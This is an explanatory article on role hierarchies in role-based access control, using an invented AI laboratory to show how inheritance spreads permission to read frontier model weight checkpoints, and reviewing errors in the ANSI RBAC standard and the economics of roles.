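# Role hierarchies and senior staff access to AI model weights

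## Model weights, roles and seniority

Organisations use role-based access control to decide who may open which files and run which commands. Administrators attach permissions to roles, which are named job functions, and then assign people to those roles. Many organisations arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. This saves administrators from repeating assignments and fits the common expectation that people in charge can see whatever their subordinates can see, but it also gives senior staff access they may never need for their own work.

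Granting access to files by seniority may matter little in an ordinary office, but it can matter a great deal at a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights can run the model without the company. The company therefore has to decide whether its research leads, managers and executives should be able to open that file because of their position or only if their work requires it.

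### Checkpoints, and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes thousands of processors weeks or months, and machines fail along the way, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The finished version that the company offers to customers is also a checkpoint. One model therefore has many checkpoints, some saved before it was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

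Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place. More importantly, a developer's usual controls (closing an account, filtering requests, withdrawing a version) work only on requests that pass through its own servers. The policy research organisation RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed some thirty experts on protecting model weights, found that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The computing power is estimated to cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, and the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. By comparison, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

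Safeguards inside the model do not help much either. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of them are in the weights, so an adversary who has the weights could strip them out and redistribute an unconstrained version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal protections also have little practical force once weights are public, citing the alleged military use of models that Meta had released openly under a licence forbidding it. Meta released those models deliberately, but a thief, who has agreed to no licence, would hardly be easier to restrain.

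It is hard to establish how often model weights are leaked or stolen. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These findings are compatible if a leak need not be a theft. The absence of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's experts also generally agreed that people inside an organisation are a significant source of risk, and a role hierarchy determines what access those people have.

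Frontier weights take up terabytes, which gives them some protection because copying that much data is easier to notice or block. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize the architecture and leave with it. RAND warns against relying too heavily on size, because compressed copies that keep only four bits of each weight still perform decently, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. It advises security teams to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

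### Reading a checkpoint and using a model

Checkpoint-read is permission to open or copy a checkpoint file in usable form. Companies encrypt these files, so a person who can copy an encrypted file but cannot obtain the key cannot run the model and does not have checkpoint-read. Inference access is permission to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without being able to copy its weights. Every customer of a chatbot has inference access to the model behind it.

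The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists training, inference, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal mechanisms among the operations that require direct weight access. During inference, however, the server loads the weights, and the person asking the question does not need access to them. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them.

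A permission's name does not always show what kind of access it provides. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight, chosen by its position. A user can extract the whole model by running the program repeatedly. An engineer can extract weights in a similar way with a tool that runs the model on any loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) and returns the result. Permission to use either tool without limit therefore amounts to checkpoint-read.

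Inference access also carries a risk, because someone can collect a model's outputs in bulk and train a different model on them, a process called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, China-based AI companies are doing this to American frontier models. But the distiller gets only an imitation, and has to get it through the company's own servers, where staff can look for abnormal volumes of queries and end the access by suspending the account. Withdrawing checkpoint-read from an employee prevents further copies but does nothing about one the employee has already made.

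### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

The usual vocabulary for role-based access control comes from *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001), by Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, a draft for what became an American national standard. They define a user as a human being, noting that the definition could be extended to machines or autonomous agents but leaving these out for simplicity. A role is a job function within an organisation. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects. For example, reading is an operation and a checkpoint file is an object.

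One list pairs users with the roles they hold, and another pairs roles with the permissions they carry. Users get permissions only through roles. Both lists are many-to-many, so one user can hold several roles and one permission can belong to several roles.

In a slightly expanded version of their cashier example, a shop has a Cashier role, with permission to open a cash drawer and record sales, and a Cashier Supervisor role, with permission to acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open drawer. The shop assigns Mary to Cashier and John to Cashier Supervisor, and makes Cashier Supervisor senior to Cashier. John can therefore do whatever Mary can, although he is not directly assigned to Cashier. He is an authorised user of Cashier, because a role's authorised users are the people assigned to it directly and everyone assigned to a role senior to it.

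John's permissions at any moment depend on his session, which begins when he signs in. During a session, a user activates some of their available roles and has the combined permissions of those roles. John might activate only Cashier while he is serving at a till. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe a rule that a shop could impose, requiring John to drop the Cashier role, and so close his drawer, before he switches to Cashier Supervisor. This prevents him from acknowledging corrections to a drawer that he has open.

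Least privilege is the principle that people should have no more access than their work requires. It applies both when an administrator assigns roles and when a user activates them. Activating only the roles a task requires mainly guards against accidents, and Ferraiolo and colleagues say it can contain the damage from inadvertent errors. This practice does much less to stop dishonest users, who can activate any role they are entitled to at any time unless another rule prevents it.

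Hardly anyone objects to least privilege itself. RAND includes it in the lowest of its five security levels, which is meant to stop amateurs, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) extends it to outside testers, who might get temporary accounts that deactivate automatically and give access only to the information their role needs. People disagree about what access a job requires, and in particular about whether someone who directs the people handling a checkpoint needs to be able to read it.

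### An invented laboratory

The consequences are easier to count in an invented laboratory, not modelled on any real company. It employs 434 people, each directly assigned to exactly one of eleven roles.

| Role | People directly assigned | Work | Checkpoint-read assigned to the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Staff | 300 | General research, with inference access to models | No |
| Pretraining Engineer | 20 | Runs the training of new models | Yes |
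| Evaluation Researcher | 40 | Tests what models can do | No |
| Research Lead | 12 | Directs a research team | No |
| Head of Research | 2 | Directs the research leads | No |
| Infrastructure Engineer | 30 | Maintains the computing systems | No |
| Storage Operator | 6 | Maintains the systems that hold checkpoints | Yes |
| Infrastructure Manager | 5 | Directs infrastructure staff | No |
| Security Reviewer | 15 | Approves access requests | No |
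| Security Manager | 3 | Directs security staff | No |
| Chief Technology Officer | 1 | Directs all technical work | No |

If no role inherits from another, only the 20 Pretraining Engineers and the 6 Storage Operators can read a checkpoint. These 26 people are about 6 per cent of the staff, and they include none of the 23 people who direct others.

### What "senior" can mean

Seniority in this laboratory does not by itself give anyone permissions. A Research Lead is senior in the usual sense because she directs a team, sets its priorities and judges its members' work. A Pretraining Engineer with no reports may also be senior, because he has been training models for ten years and colleagues bring him the problems they cannot solve.

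In a role hierarchy, seniority is a relation between roles rather than people. One role is senior to another if it inherits the other's permissions. An administrator could make Storage Operator senior to Infrastructure Engineer because storage work requires all the ordinary infrastructure tools and a few more. This would not make the six Storage Operators managers of the 30 Infrastructure Engineers. Conversely, the laboratory could let the Head of Research direct several hundred people through a role that inherits none of the permissions of their roles.

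The meanings are easy to confuse because organisations often copy the role hierarchy from the organisation chart. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend hierarchies as a natural way to reflect "lines of authority and responsibility". Their definition of inheritance doesn't require a hierarchy to follow the chart, since it refers only to roles, permissions and users. But once an administrator has copied the chart, anyone promoted to manager gains every permission the team has.

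The case for giving "senior staff" access to the weights therefore depends on which staff are meant. The veteran engineer may have a strong claim if he has to diagnose a particular fault in a particular file. The Research Lead's claim, if she has one, rests on what supervision involves. A person whose role is merely higher in the hierarchy has made no claim, because the system grants access without anyone having to ask.

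### Inheritance and the other routes to excess access

A senior role often inherits the permissions of several other roles with different needs. Accumulation occurs when inheritance gives a role more permissions than its holders' work requires. It can happen without anyone deciding that a particular person should have a particular file. If Research Lead inherits from Pretraining Engineer, an administrator who adds a permission for the 20 engineers also adds it for the 12 leads, perhaps without thinking of them. A list of direct role assignments does not show this, so the access review functions that Ferraiolo and colleagues specify can also report the roles a user inherits.

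People can also end up with too much access without a hierarchy. A Research Lead who helps with a training run, and later with moving files between storage systems, might be assigned directly to both Pretraining Engineer and Storage Operator. Ferraiolo and colleagues require any conforming system to allow this, letting users hold several roles and use the permissions of more than one at a time. However, somebody made each of these assignments on purpose and can be asked why.

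People can also keep permissions from old jobs. A Pretraining Engineer who becomes a Research Lead, for example, keeps the engineer's access if nobody removes the earlier role assignment. Ferraiolo and colleagues count the handling of job changes among the strengths of their approach, because an administrator need only move the person from one role to another instead of revoking permissions one by one, but somebody still has to make that change. Under RAND's second security level, security teams should track who has access to what and frequently remove permissions that are no longer necessary.

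The right fix depends on which of these has happened. Removing the inheritance link between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer would not change the promoted engineer's access, and even a careful review of direct assignments would not flag a lead who inherits checkpoint-read. The same person may also hold the permission by both routes, in which case removing only one leaves their access unchanged.

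Sometimes the permission itself is too broad. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to its code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work, because the company kept most of its code in a single repository (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published by NDTV). OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. The access the five people described did not depend on rank, so changing the role hierarchy would not have narrowed it.

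## General and limited hierarchies in the ANSI standard

How far a permission passes up a role hierarchy depends on which links an administrator may create between roles. In February 2004, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved a revised version of the draft that Ferraiolo and colleagues had published in 2001, making it a national standard, INCITS 359. The standard, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), allows two kinds of hierarchy. In a general hierarchy, a role may inherit from any number of other roles. In a limited hierarchy, the roles must form a tree, so the main definition allows each role only one immediate junior.

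Role hierarchies are optional in the ANSI standard. A product can conform without any links between roles, as long as it handles users, roles, permissions and sessions correctly. An AI laboratory can therefore follow the standard without letting its managers inherit any permissions.

### The definitions

ANSI treats a hierarchy as a relation between roles, written here as r1 ≥ r2 when role r1 is senior to role r2. The relation has to be a partial order, which means that it meets three conditions:

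- Every role counts as senior to itself. This sounds odd, but it lets one formula cover both direct and inherited access.
- Seniority carries through. If Head of Research is senior to Research Lead, and Research Lead is senior to Pretraining Engineer, then Head of Research is senior to Pretraining Engineer, even though no administrator linked those two roles.
- Two different roles cannot each be senior to the other, so there are no circles.

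In *Role-Based Access Control*, a simplified rewriting of the standard, Liu and Stoller question the ban on circles. They argue that all the roles in a circle would simply have the same permissions, and that an administrator could later remove one link and go on using the rest. But they keep the ban in their versions of the standard's two hierarchies and offer circles as a separate option.

A link moves permissions up to the senior role and users down to the junior one. Writing UA for the list that pairs users with roles, and PA for the list that pairs permissions with roles, ANSI defines a role's authorised users as follows:

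authorised users of r = { u | r′ ≥ r and (u, r′) ∈ UA }

The set contains everyone assigned to r or to any role senior to it.

The authorised permissions of a role should be the mirror image. Take r and every role junior to it, and collect the permissions assigned to any of them:

authorised permissions of r = { p | r ≥ r′ and (p, r′) ∈ PA }

This is how everybody understands the standard, but it is not the formula that ANSI printed.

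### Errors in the printed formulas

In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino point out four errors in the standard's account of hierarchies. The error with the most alarming consequence is in the formula for authorised permissions, where the condition is printed as r′ ≥ r instead of r ≥ r′. As printed, the formula gives a role the permissions of its seniors.

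Suppose the laboratory makes Pretraining Engineer senior to Research Staff to give engineers the general research tools without a separate assignment. Under the printed formula, all 300 Research Staff gain the 20 engineers' checkpoint-read permission, and the engineers do not gain the tools.

A careful programmer would probably notice the mistake, because the accompanying English describes permissions as moving up the hierarchy, and the formula for UserPermissions, a function that lists everything a user may do, has the roles in the right order. But a formal definition is meant to spare programmers from guessing which of two statements to follow.

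The formula for limited hierarchies is wrong in a different way. It is supposed to give each role at most one immediate junior, and it reads:

for all roles r, r1 and r2: if r ≥ r1 and r ≥ r2, then r1 = r2

The formula is too strict because ≥ covers all juniors, not only immediate ones. In a chain of three roles, the top role is senior to both of the others, so the formula requires those two to be the same role. Li and colleagues conclude that it limits a hierarchy to two levels. Taken literally, it doesn't allow even two, because every role is senior to itself. If we put r in place of r1, the formula requires any junior of r to be r, so it allows only a hierarchy with no links between roles.

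Li and colleagues would replace ≥ in this formula with ≫, the symbol for immediate seniority, but the definition of ≫ is also faulty. One role should be immediately senior to another when no third role lies between them, but the printed condition lets the senior role itself count as that third role. Since every role is senior to itself, the senior role always counts as lying between the two, and no role has an immediate junior other than itself.

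Li and colleagues correct the condition so that the role in between must differ from both ends. The condition also needs to require that the two ends differ from each other, because otherwise each role still counts as its own immediate junior. In a limited hierarchy, the command for adding a link runs only if the senior role has no immediate junior yet, and a role that is its own immediate junior can never meet that precondition. Liu and Stoller report that the precondition is always false, and blame the definition of immediate inheritance.

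The remaining error is in an English sentence, under which r1 inherits r2 if r1 has all of r2's privileges. This makes inheritance depend on which permissions the roles happen to have. If checkpoint-read were the only permission of both Pretraining Engineer and Storage Operator, each role would inherit from the other, which the ban on circles forbids. The hierarchy could also change whenever an administrator granted or withdrew a permission, even if no one changed a link. Instead, administrators must create the links, and the links must determine which permissions are inherited.

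It is uncertain whether the current edition corrects these errors. Three of the people who wrote the 2001 draft, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, replied to the critique in the same magazine issue with *RBAC Standard Rationale* (2007). They thanked the critics for pointing out some technical errors, without listing them, and noted that anyone could propose an amendment, which typically takes a few months. The standards committee, INCITS, published a new edition in 2012 and reaffirmed it in 2017 and 2022. ANSI's web shop lists no amendments or corrections to INCITS's *Information technology* (2012).

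In *A formal validation of the RBAC ANSI 2012 standard using B*, Huynh, Frappier and colleagues (2016) checked the new edition with the B method, a mathematical notation for specifying software. They found logical errors, inconsistencies and missing preconditions, among other problems, and concluded that human review is not enough to produce an error-free standard. Their summary doesn't identify particular formulas, so the backwards permission formula may or may not be among the errors they found. A programmer working from the 2012 edition should check the direction of that formula before relying on it.

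The rest of this section uses the corrected definitions.

### Trees, inverted trees and lattices

"Tree" can describe two opposite kinds of role hierarchy. In an ordinary tree, which has its root at the top like an organisation chart, each role has at most one immediate senior but may have several immediate juniors, so the top role can pool the permissions of many branches. In an inverted tree, which has its root at the bottom, each role has at most one immediate junior, but several roles may inherit from the same one.

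An inverted tree is useful for sharing permissions. The laboratory could put Research Staff at the bottom, with Pretraining Engineer and Evaluation Researcher separately above it, so that both inherit the general research tools. No role could sit directly above both Pretraining Engineer and Evaluation Researcher, because each role in an inverted tree can have only one immediate junior. Li and colleagues note that an inverted tree does not let a role aggregate the permissions of several others.

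A general hierarchy can be a lattice, which is a partial order in which any two roles have a lowest common senior and a highest common junior. In a company with a finite number of roles, a lattice has one role at the top that inherits everything. A general hierarchy does not have to be a lattice, so an administrator can leave two branches without a common senior.

| Shape | Restriction | Can separate branches share a junior role? | Can one role pool separate branches? |
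|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | At most one immediate senior per role | No | Yes |
| Inverted tree | At most one immediate junior per role | Yes | No |
| Lattice | Any two roles have a lowest common senior and a highest common junior | Yes | Yes, and the top role pools them all |
| Any other general hierarchy | No circles | Yes | Yes, wherever an administrator adds the links |

The standard's main definition of a limited hierarchy describes an inverted tree, in which managers cannot pool the permissions of separate teams. One of its annexes, which is a binding part of the standard, describes the command for adding a link in a limited hierarchy as restricted to a single "ascendant (or descendent)". That wording would also allow an ordinary tree, in which managers can pool those permissions. A company that buys a product with "limited hierarchies" should therefore ask which restriction the product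 enforces.

### Forty-six people

Suppose the laboratory copies part of its organisation chart into a general hierarchy. Chief Technology Officer is senior to Head of Research, which is senior to Research Lead. Research Lead is senior to Pretraining Engineer and Evaluation Researcher. Infrastructure Manager is senior to Infrastructure Engineer and Storage Operator. The other roles stay unconnected.

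The laboratory has not changed any direct assignments, so 20 Pretraining Engineers and 6 Storage Operators still have the checkpoint-read permission through their own roles. Now 12 Research Leads, 2 Heads of Research and the Chief Technology Officer also inherit it from Pretraining Engineer, and 5 Infrastructure Managers inherit it from Storage Operator. In total, 46 people, about 11 per cent of the staff, have the permission, 20 of them only by inheritance. Of the 23 people who direct others, only the three Security Managers lack it.

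Adding a link from Chief Technology Officer to Infrastructure Manager would not change the total, which already includes the Chief Technology Officer, but it would give that person a second route to the same files.

To find these 46 people, an administrator needs the standard's AuthorizedUsers function, which includes users through inheritance and returns 35 for Pretraining Engineer and 11 for Storage Operator. The AssignedUsers function returns only direct assignments, 20 and 6 respectively. Both functions take a role as input, so the administrator must already know which roles carry checkpoint-read. Functions that list the permissions of a role or a user are optional because, according to ANSI's rationale, many well-accepted products do not provide them.

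The laboratory could not build this structure under the main definition of a limited hierarchy, because Research Lead and Infrastructure Manager each have two immediate juniors. The administrator would have to choose one of the two links to keep for each role. If the roles above Research Lead stay as they are, there are four possible hierarchies.

| Research Lead inherits from | Infrastructure Manager inherits from | People with checkpoint-read | Of these, by inheritance only |
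|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Researcher | Infrastructure Engineer | 26 | 0 |
| Evaluation Researcher | Storage Operator | 31 | 5 |
| Pretraining Engineer | Infrastructure Engineer | 41 | 15 |
| Pretraining Engineer | Storage Operator | 46 | 20 |

The limited hierarchy can therefore leave access the same as it would be without any hierarchy, or spread it as widely as the general one. It restricts the number of links between roles, regardless of which permissions are dangerous.

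A limited hierarchy can even increase the number of people who can read checkpoints. An administrator who wants the research leads to have the permissions of both research roles can meet the limit of one immediate junior per role by putting the roles in a chain. If Research Lead is senior to Pretraining Engineer, and Pretraining Engineer is senior to Evaluation Researcher, the leads inherit from both. The only side effect is that the 20 pretraining engineers also get the evaluation researchers' permissions. But if the administrator reverses the order of the two research roles, all 40 evaluation researchers get checkpoint-read. The number of people with that permission is then 81 if Infrastructure Manager inherits from Infrastructure Engineer, or 86 if it inherits from Storage Operator, compared with 46 in the general hierarchy.

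Liu and Stoller see little motivation for limited hierarchies. They accept that inheriting from several roles may give a role too much power, but they point out that this can happen in other ways, and that a company needs other controls for it anyway. The laboratory's numbers support this view, at least if the purpose is to protect checkpoints. A limited hierarchy forces the administrator to choose one junior role for each manager, which might make some administrators think harder. But this is a weak safeguard, and someone still has to decide who should have the permission.

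### Deleting a temporary link

Li and colleagues' most important criticism concerns changes to the hierarchy, particularly what happens when an administrator adds a link and later deletes it.

In the safest of the four limited hierarchies, Research Lead inherits from Evaluation Researcher and 26 people have checkpoint-read. Before a release, the evaluation team needs to examine checkpoints directly for a week, so an administrator makes Evaluation Researcher senior to Pretraining Engineer. This creates the chain described above, in which 81 people have checkpoint-read: the original 26, the 40 evaluation researchers, and the 15 people in the three roles above them. The administrator may well have considered only the 40 researchers and overlooked the other 15.

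A week later, the administrator deletes the link. Whether the total returns to 26 depends on how the product treats implied links, which exist only because seniority carries through intermediate roles. While the temporary link was in place, it implied that Research Lead, Head of Research and Chief Technology Officer were senior to Pretraining Engineer. If the product preserves implied links, the 40 researchers lose the permission but the 15 people above them keep it, which makes the total 41.

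Nobody decided that these 15 people should have checkpoint-read. They got it because researchers below them needed it for a week, and they still have it after the researchers have lost it. An administrator who checks only the evaluation team will find nothing wrong. Running AuthorizedUsers on Pretraining Engineer would reveal the problem by returning 35 people instead of 20.

Li and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, deleting implied links along with the link that gave rise to them, can also go wrong. Suppose the laboratory starts instead with the general hierarchy, in which Research Lead is directly senior to both research roles and 46 people have checkpoint-read. The administrator adds the same temporary link from Evaluation Researcher to Pretraining Engineer. Evaluation Researcher now lies between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer, so the link from Research Lead to Pretraining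 Engineer is no longer immediate, and the system stops treating it as a separate link. When the administrator deletes the temporary link, Research Lead loses its connection to Pretraining Engineer as well. The leads, the heads and the Chief Technology Officer lose access that the laboratory had deliberately given them, and the number of people with checkpoint-read falls to 31.

For a laboratory worried about theft, losing access by mistake is the better failure, because the people affected will complain. But this case also creates a security problem, since the standard's command for deleting a link works only on immediate links. If the laboratory decided during that week to stop its leads from reading checkpoints, the administrator could not simply delete the link between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer, even though somebody had explicitly created it.

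The standard does not settle which behaviour a product should have. Its formula for deletion drops the implied links, but its annex leaves the choice to whoever builds the product. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu wrote in their reply that implied links stay in place under the standard, which contradicts the formula. A company therefore cannot tell from a claim of conformance how deleting a link will affect its managers' access.

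Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to storing only the finished partial order, which does not distinguish the links an administrator added from those that followed from them. They propose storing the added links and deriving the rest. In the example that began with 26 people, the system would store the links from Chief Technology Officer to Head of Research, from Head of Research to Research Lead, and from Research Lead to Evaluation Researcher. Adding the temporary link creates a fourth entry, and deleting it leaves the original three, from which the system derives the original access. The same method restores the 46 in the other example, because the system never deleted the direct link from Research Lead to Pretraining Engineer. Liu and Stoller's specification also stores the links that administrators create.

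Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, who wrote the standard, replied that an administrator could meet a temporary need in other ways, such as delegation, and that it wasn't clear that anyone should modify a hierarchy for this purpose. For checkpoints this is good advice. The laboratory could have assigned the evaluation researchers who needed the files directly to a suitable role for a week, without giving the people above them access. However, a laboratory that reorganises its teams, or decides that a link was a mistake, has to delete a link that was meant to be permanent, and will then face the same uncertainty about what remains. Li and colleagues' proposal seems better, since it requires only a list of links and lets administrators undo their changes.

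### Three readings of inheritance

Forty-six people can reach a checkpoint through a role, but the steps they must take to open one depend on what inheritance means while they are signed in. Li and colleagues distinguish three interpretations. A Research Lead whose role is senior to Pretraining Engineer shows how they differ.

Under user inheritance, she becomes an authorised user of Pretraining Engineer. She can activate that role in a session and then read checkpoints. The Research Lead role does not acquire the permission, so if she activates only Research Lead, she cannot open the files.

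Under permission inheritance, the Research Lead role acquires checkpoint-read from Pretraining Engineer. A lead has the permission whenever she activates Research Lead, and she doesn't need to know that Pretraining Engineer exists. If the system has no other kind of inheritance, she cannot activate Pretraining Engineer.

Under activation inheritance, activating Research Lead also activates Pretraining Engineer in the same session, and the lead gets checkpoint-read from the junior role. If this is the only kind of inheritance, she can't activate Pretraining Engineer separately. Activation inheritance makes sense only where users have sessions and can have several roles active at once, which the standard requires but some products do not allow.

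A system may combine these readings. The same 46 people can reach a checkpoint under any of them, so choosing one over another does not reduce the number of people with access. It does affect how often the permission is active. Under user inheritance alone, a lead who spends the day reviewing plans has no working access to the weights unless she activates the Pretraining Engineer role. A mistaken command would fail, and so would malicious software that could use only the roles already active in her session, but a dishonest lead could still activate the role. Under permission or activation inheritance, the lead has checkpoint-read all day while doing her ordinary work. Li and colleagues find that user inheritance makes least privilege easier to achieve, while permission inheritance is more convenient.

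It is hard to tell which reading the standard adopts. In the annex, ANSI lets the product's builder decide whether activating a role also activates its juniors. Li and colleagues infer from the function for activating a role that the standard combines user and permission inheritance, without activation inheritance. But the function that decides whether to allow an action grants access only if an administrator has assigned the permission directly to one of the session's active roles, and ANSI does not redefine it for systems with hierarchies. Taken literally, it would refuse checkpoint-read to a lead who had activated only Research Lead, even though UserPermissions would list that permission as hers, which amounts to user inheritance alone. Many readers would probably consider this another oversight, but a builder who followed the text exactly could arrive at it.

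Li and colleagues recommend that systems always use user and permission inheritance together, and add activation inheritance wherever several roles can be active at once, partly because rules that keep conflicting roles apart are otherwise easier to evade. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu objected that the standard treats user and permission inheritance as a single idea, and that varying the meaning of a hierarchy with the circumstances would confuse practitioners. They also called the account of activation inheritance incorrect, saying that the standard lets a user activate a junior role directly. This last objection does not apply, because Li and colleagues were describing activation inheritance on its own, and it is user inheritance that lets a user activate a junior role. The concern about confusion is stronger, but builders are also likely to cause confusion if they have to guess what a hierarchy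 means.

The distinction matters in practice when a company manages roles in one place and stores its files in another. ANSI notes that some organisations manage their hierarchy centrally but not their permissions, and that in these systems the hierarchy determines which users belong to each role. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu describe one such product, the Role Control Center, developed by the US standards agency NIST. It creates groups on each connected system and fills them according to users' roles and the links between roles. When someone signs in to one of those systems, all of their groups are active.

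In the laboratory, such a product could put the 12 leads, the 2 heads and the Chief Technology Officer into the storage system's group for Pretraining Engineers. They would have checkpoint-read as soon as they signed in. The storage system would list 35 group members without distinguishing the 20 who train models from the 15 who inherited membership.

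## The case for letting senior roles inherit

Role hierarchies were designed to give senior roles every permission their juniors have. Ferraiolo and colleagues call hierarchies "arguably the single most desirable feature" to add to basic role-based access control. They say hierarchies let administrators reproduce an organisation's lines of authority in its computer systems and avoid entering the same permissions repeatedly.

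The company in the invented laboratory already trusts a Research Lead to decide what her engineers train and to judge whether they have done it well, so it would seem odd to give her fewer permissions than the people she directs. Inheritance also lets an administrator combine smaller roles into a larger one, so a lead whose team both trains and tests models gets the permissions for both kinds of work.

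A defender of inheritance could add that denying a senior staff member read access to checkpoints achieves little, because she can tell an engineer to open the file for her. This is partly right, but the engineer then knows about the request and can ask why she wants the file or report her. With inherited access, she can open the file without anyone's help.

### Fifty assignments or three hundred

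Ferraiolo and colleagues observe that organisations often have general permissions that many people use, and that assigning them to each role separately would be inefficient and cumbersome.

Suppose Research Staff, the laboratory's largest role, holds 50 routine permissions, such as reading internal documents, running small experiments and sending requests to models. Five other roles need the same permissions: Pretraining Engineer, Evaluation Researcher, Research Lead, Head of Research and Chief Technology Officer. If an administrator assigns the permissions to each role separately, they must make 300 assignments across the six roles.

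With inheritance, the administrator needs only 50 entries plus six links between roles. Two new links make Pretraining Engineer and Evaluation Researcher senior to Research Staff. The other four already connect those two roles to the leads, the heads and the Chief Technology Officer in the general hierarchy. The administrator therefore maintains 56 entries instead of 300.

The saving recurs whenever permissions change. If the laboratory adopts a new research tool, the administrator adds one permission assignment instead of six. Withdrawing a tool also takes one change, which is good for security because an administrator who has to remove a permission from six roles may forget one.

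The comparison with 300 entries overstates the hierarchy's savings. Since a user can hold several roles, the administrator could leave the 50 permissions where they are and also assign the 75 people in the other five roles to Research Staff. This takes 125 entries, plus a second assignment for everyone who later joins one of those five roles. Compared with this approach, the hierarchy saves about 70 entries rather than 244.

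### The 2007 reply

Li and colleagues criticized the standard for defining a hierarchy as a partial order and proposed interpreting inheritance differently in different kinds of system. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu defended their original choices on both points in *RBAC Standard Rationale*.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu denied that the partial order was an unconsidered leftover from older access control models. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had started with a tree in 1992, and Sandhu and other researchers later moved to a partial order for more flexibility. Since many other authors accepted the change, the three inferred that the flexibility was useful.

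The laboratory's six links would break a rule that allowed each role only one immediate senior, because Research Staff sits directly below two roles. They would also break a rule that allowed each role only one immediate junior, because Research Lead sits directly above two. Under either rule, an administrator would have to drop a link or rearrange the roles.

They argued that inheritance should have a single meaning because a family of access control models should add features without changing what its basic concepts mean. An administrator who sees Research Lead above Pretraining Engineer can then conclude that leads can read any checkpoints the engineers can, without checking which kind of inheritance the system uses.

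These are good reasons to prefer one kind of hierarchy to another, but they do not show which roles a company should link. Partial orders are widely accepted among researchers, which suggests that they are a convenient way to describe organisations, though it is much weaker evidence that a Head of Research should be able to copy a model.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu also concede that, in their experience, the main difficulty for people using the standard is constructing the roles and hierarchies, which researchers and practitioners broadly agree is difficult and costly. This reduces the saving, because the laboratory's administrator must work out which roles should inherit from which before getting to 56 entries.

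### What the economic study measured

*Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) estimated how much American organisations had saved by using roles. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, carried out the study for NIST, which had developed much of the approach.

A survey of managers of access control systems ran between July and September 2010, and more than 150 firms gave enough detail for the economic analysis. The organisations that answered the survey or gave interviews employed 2 million people, about 4.5 per cent of the workforce of organisations with more than 500 employees.

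O'Connor and Loomis compared roles mainly with access control lists, in which administrators attach a list of permitted users to each file or system. They estimated the working hours that roles saved and multiplied them by twice the average wage, to cover benefits and overheads. They then scaled up the result using the share of employees who got at least some permissions through roles, which they put at about 41 per cent in 2009. The savings for a financial firm in that year were as follows:

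| Source of the saving | Hours saved per employee per year | Value per employee per year |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators spend less time granting and removing permissions | 0.035 | $2.38 |
| New staff and people changing jobs wait less for access | 0.55 | $29.80 |
| Technical and business managers spend less time maintaining access rules | about 1.2 | $110.74 |
| Total | about 1.8 | $142.92 |

More than three-quarters of the saving comes from making the rules easier to maintain, and very little from reducing administrators' typing. One respondent explained that business managers, who have to approve access, understand a business role but not the technical name of a permission.

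Introducing roles cost an average of $241 per employee and took about 18 months. O'Connor and Loomis estimate total savings of $11.1 billion from 1994 to 2009. Subtracting $5.0 billion for adoption and $69 million for software development leaves a net benefit of about $6.0 billion. On its website, NIST cites a smaller figure of $1.1 billion, which is the part of the net benefit that O'Connor and Loomis attribute to the agency's research because it made the technology available a year earlier and cheaper to develop.

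The estimates are rough. In the questionnaire, firms that used roles guessed how many more people they would need to maintain their access rules without roles, so the largest saving depends at least partly on managers' opinions of a system they had chosen. But O'Connor and Loomis left out smaller organisations and several industries, which probably makes the national total too low.

The main problem for the argument about seniority, though, is that the questionnaire did not cover hierarchies. The savings come from using roles instead of access control lists, so a laboratory with no links between its roles could expect most of the same savings. O'Connor and Loomis write in their background chapter that inheritance can simplify administration by reducing the number of roles to which administrators assign users and permissions. But they add that only hierarchical organisations benefit, and that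 elsewhere the extra complexity may outweigh the saving.

A research laboratory may not be hierarchical in the required sense. A researcher might report to one lead while working on a training run that another lead directs, and both might depend on an engineer who reports to neither. If an administrator included all these relationships in the role hierarchy, permissions would spread widely, but a hierarchy based only on reporting lines would leave out much of the work.

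The amounts are also small compared with the value of a frontier model. At $143 per employee, the laboratory's 434 people would save about $62,000 a year from the whole system of roles, including any saving from inheritance. The laboratory is smaller than the organisations in the study, and its staff probably earn more, but even ten times that saving would be less than 1 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites as the reported cost of training GPT-4.

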